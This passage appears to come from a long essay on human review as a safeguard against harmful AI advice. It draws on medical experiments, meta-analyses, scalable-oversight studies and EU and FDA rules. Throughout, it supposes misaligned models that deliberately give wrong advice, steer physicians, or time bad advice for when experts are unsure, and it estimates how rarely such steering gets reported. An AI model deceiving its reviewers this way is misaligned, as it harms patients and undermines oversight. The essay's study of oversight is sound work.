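The catch rate is roughly k × h, where k is the expert's chance of being right unaided and h is the chance that an expert who would have been right doesn't give in to wrong advice. Review therefore fails when experts would have made the model's mistakes themselves. In several of the experiments, k was only about 0.5, so even experts who never gave in to wrong advice would have missed about half of it.

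Some evidence is more encouraging. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, groups combining people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because the two made systematically different errors that partly cancelled out. But the researchers pooled diagnoses that people and AI systems had made separately. A physician who reads the AI's diagnosis first may adopt its error and lose the benefit of independent judgment.

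A model's deliberate errors might overlap less with the expert's own errors than its accidental errors do. An aligned model mostly errs on questions it can't work out, and those tend to be hard for people too. A misaligned model can also give wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly, including ones any specialist would get right. That should raise k, unless the model gives bad advice only when it predicts that the specialist will be unsure.

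### Models that outperform their reviewers

The more capable the model, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

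The table gives the results for people working with AI as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. A g of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| With whichever was better, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
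| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The AI usually helped people, but when people were less accurate than the AI, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They point to an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When it was identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%.

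For birds, the AI was right in an average of 73 of every 100 cases and people were right in 90, so people must have caught at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or 63%. For hotel reviews, people changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than the reverse, so they were four points less accurate than if they had always agreed with it.

Newer models have not removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier review for generative AI, using 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers,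 and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the pattern is the same as in the earlier review, which people carried out.

The newer analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task, but this association doesn't show that the division caused the improvement. Dividing the work would also be risky with a misaligned model if nobody checked the model's share.

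*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the trial by Goh and colleagues, the language model alone scored 92%, while physicians who could consult it scored 76%. A hospital that cared only about average scores would have a reason to remove the physician.

But an AI's score when working alone is the wrong benchmark for a safeguard, because the AI was presumably doing its best in those tests. A misaligned model might score just as well and then behave differently with patients. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves say that comparing people working with AI to people working alone can be the right test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI doesn't share human values.

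Review is harder when the model knows more than the reviewer. Research on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves is called scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two simple oversight methods on lay people who knew that the model was usually but not always right. In the first experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but not more accurate overall. In the second experiment, people checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

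Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people talking to a model had outperformed both the model alone and unaided people. Much of that success may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. On factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. This strategy works only while people can correctly answer some questions that the model gets wrong, and that advantage shrinks as models improve. It offers no protection when the person doesn't know the answer and the model is steering them toward a wrong one.

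### Review as a source of reports

Experts can report bad advice as well as reject it. A physician who rejects a dangerous recommendation without reporting it protects one patient, but a report that leads the hospital to withdraw the model also protects later patients. Reporting can therefore be valuable even if experts catch only a small share of bad advice.

Only two of the 225 neurocritical care physicians suspected that the model was steering them. At that rate, about nine in 1,000 users would report it if everyone who was suspicious spoke up. This estimate is based on two people, so the number could plausibly be from one to about 32.

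Nine reports are useful only if they go to the same place and stand out from false alarms. Suppose 5% of physicians would suspect steering even with a sound model. The table shows the expected number of reports and how much false alarms would typically vary by chance (roughly the square root of their expected number).

| Users whose reports are pooled | False alarms | Typical chance variation | Extra reports if the model steers |
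|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 7 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 22 | 89 |

A hospital with 100 users would notice nothing. With 1,000 users, nine extra reports could easily be due to chance. With 10,000, the extra 89 would be about four times the usual variation and hard to dismiss. Fewer false alarms would help just as much. If only 1% of physicians raised one, 1,000 users would produce ten false alarms, give or take three, and nine extra reports would probably attract attention.

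This comparison requires knowing the normal number of false alarms. If a model has steered its users since it was deployed, its own history provides no clean baseline, though reports about another developer's model might. The content of the reports matters too. Nine complaints about the same drug are stronger evidence than nine unrelated ones, and an investigator can look up the cases and check whether the advice was wrong.

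Even with a perfect reporting system, the first report would come late. The physicians in the trial made roughly 600 harmful decisions with the adversarial model, or about 300 for each physician who suspected steering. At that rate, if 1,000 physicians each received one steered recommendation a month and followed half of them, about 18 days would pass before the first suspicion. Each further day of investigation would allow about 16 more harmful decisions. A model that steered this rarely would probably arouse less suspicion per decision than the one in the trial, so the delay could be much longer.

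People also have to bother to report errors, and the health workers in Nigeria seldom did.

### What the law assumes about reviewers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use (the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text). These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that they be able to "remain aware" of it.

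The article sets no minimum catch rate. It requires a second reviewer only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two people must separately confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each reviewer independently caught half of the wrong matches, together they would catch 75%, but the second reviewer would add very little if both found the same wrong matches convincing. If each independently rejected 10% of the correct matches, the pair would reject 19%.

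None of these duties applies yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*), such as medical devices (Morgan Lewis, 2026). The EU set these later dates in an amendment published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

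Article 14 may never apply to most medical AI. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a separate proposal under which the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer cover medical devices by default. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) reports that Germany's TÜV association, which represents testing and certification companies, was still warning against the proposal at the end of September 2026.

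Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias will achieve much. The duty falls on the company that provides the system, but the organisation that uses it controls many causes of the bias, such as workload and training. Providers may simply add a notice that automation bias exists. The experiments on warnings suggest that such a notice would not work reliably. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer was biased requires knowing what the right decision was.

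They also warn that providers could comply by making reviewers too suspicious. This would raise f as well as c, and some of the resulting harm would fall on the people affected by the decisions.

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check medical software's reasoning can partly substitute for regulatory review of the product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the law exempts some decision-support software, and in January 2026 the agency revised its non-binding guidance on which software qualifies. According to the National Law Review's summary, software is probably exempt if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options instead of commands, and makes its reasoning clear enough for a clinician to evaluate. Software that interprets images, gives urgent directives or hides its logic is likely to be regulated.

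The evidence that explanations and citations help experts catch wrong advice is limited, since physicians who could read the sources behind CORA's answers still caught only about a third of its errors.

The FDA now discusses automation bias under the requirement that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. According to a second article in the National Law Review, it will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, points out that the agency supports its concern with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute, and gives this as a reason to doubt the concern. The later medical experiments would have been better evidence for the FDA's concern.

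The 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single answer as a device. In the new guidance, the FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. A physician who sees only one recommendation has no list of alternatives to prompt them to reconsider it.

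Generative AI may get separate rules. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it, including how to monitor them after release, when pooled reports would matter most. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for the safety of these devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them.

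### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Ben Green made the best-known case against requiring human oversight of algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests they can't. He also argued that having a human reviewer gives false reassurance about a faulty algorithm and lets its vendor and the agency using it avoid blame. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, similarly says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

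One reply is that Green's first claim is too broad. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, for example, compensated for many of the faulty risk scores. Catching even half of a misaligned model's harmful advice would also be valuable.

The second claim still holds despite this reply, because false reassurance can cancel out a real benefit. Suppose an agency would normally refuse any system that was wrong more than 5% of the time, but accepts one that is wrong 10% of the time because an expert will review it. If the expert catches half of the errors, the error rate only falls back to the agency's usual 5% limit, plus any errors the expert adds.

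Laux and Ruschemeier defend the EU's rule differently, arguing that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate some human error to keep decisions in human hands. On that view, oversight can be worth requiring even if it doesn't improve accuracy. This is a reasonable argument about who should decide on someone's benefits or bail, but a much weaker one about safety, since a physician who signs an order after being steered by the AI's advice keeps the decision only in name.

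Green proposes instead that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review both. For a hospital, this would mean measuring c and f, for instance with planted errors, before relying on its physicians. Laux and Ruschemeier want something similar within the existing law. They read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias, and they want the technical standards to refer to current research on that bias.

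### Are physicians a fair proxy?

Physicians seem to be a favorable case for expert review. They train for years, the law holds them responsible for their mistakes, and many of their cases have an agreed right answer. People who oversee an advanced model's work on new research problems may have much less to check it against. The main reasons physicians miss errors, such as the effort of checking, also apply outside medicine.

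However, overseers of advanced AI could have advantages that physicians lack. Physicians expect a clinical tool to make mistakes but not to mislead them, whereas a safety team can assume from the start that a model might mislead them. Shah and colleagues propose treating a powerful model like an untrusted insider at a company, limiting its access and monitoring it constantly. With no patient waiting, a safety team can also ask the model the same question many times, compare its answers with another model's and test it on problems with known solutions.

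It is unclear how much suspicion alone would help. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment had good reason to be suspicious but still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. A specialist team might do better, but it would have to avoid rejecting so much sound work that the model became useless.

In other ways physicians have an easier job, because they can examine the patient and get evidence that didn't pass through the model. Someone reviewing a long research report may have only the model's account of what it did. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability between AI systems and people widens, especially when the systems work at machine speed and scale. For sufficiently powerful systems, they plan to use AI to help with oversight rather than rely purely on people.

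The comparison may depend most on whether people can check an answer that they couldn't have found themselves. Using the product k × h means assuming that a reviewer has to know the right answer. This is roughly true of diagnosis, but a mathematician can check a proof with a program without being able to write the proof, and an engineer can test some kinds of software thoroughly. For such work, results from medicine are probably too pessimistic. They are a closer guide to advice about which research to pursue or whether a new system is safe to release, where it may take years to find out that a plausible recommendation was wrong.
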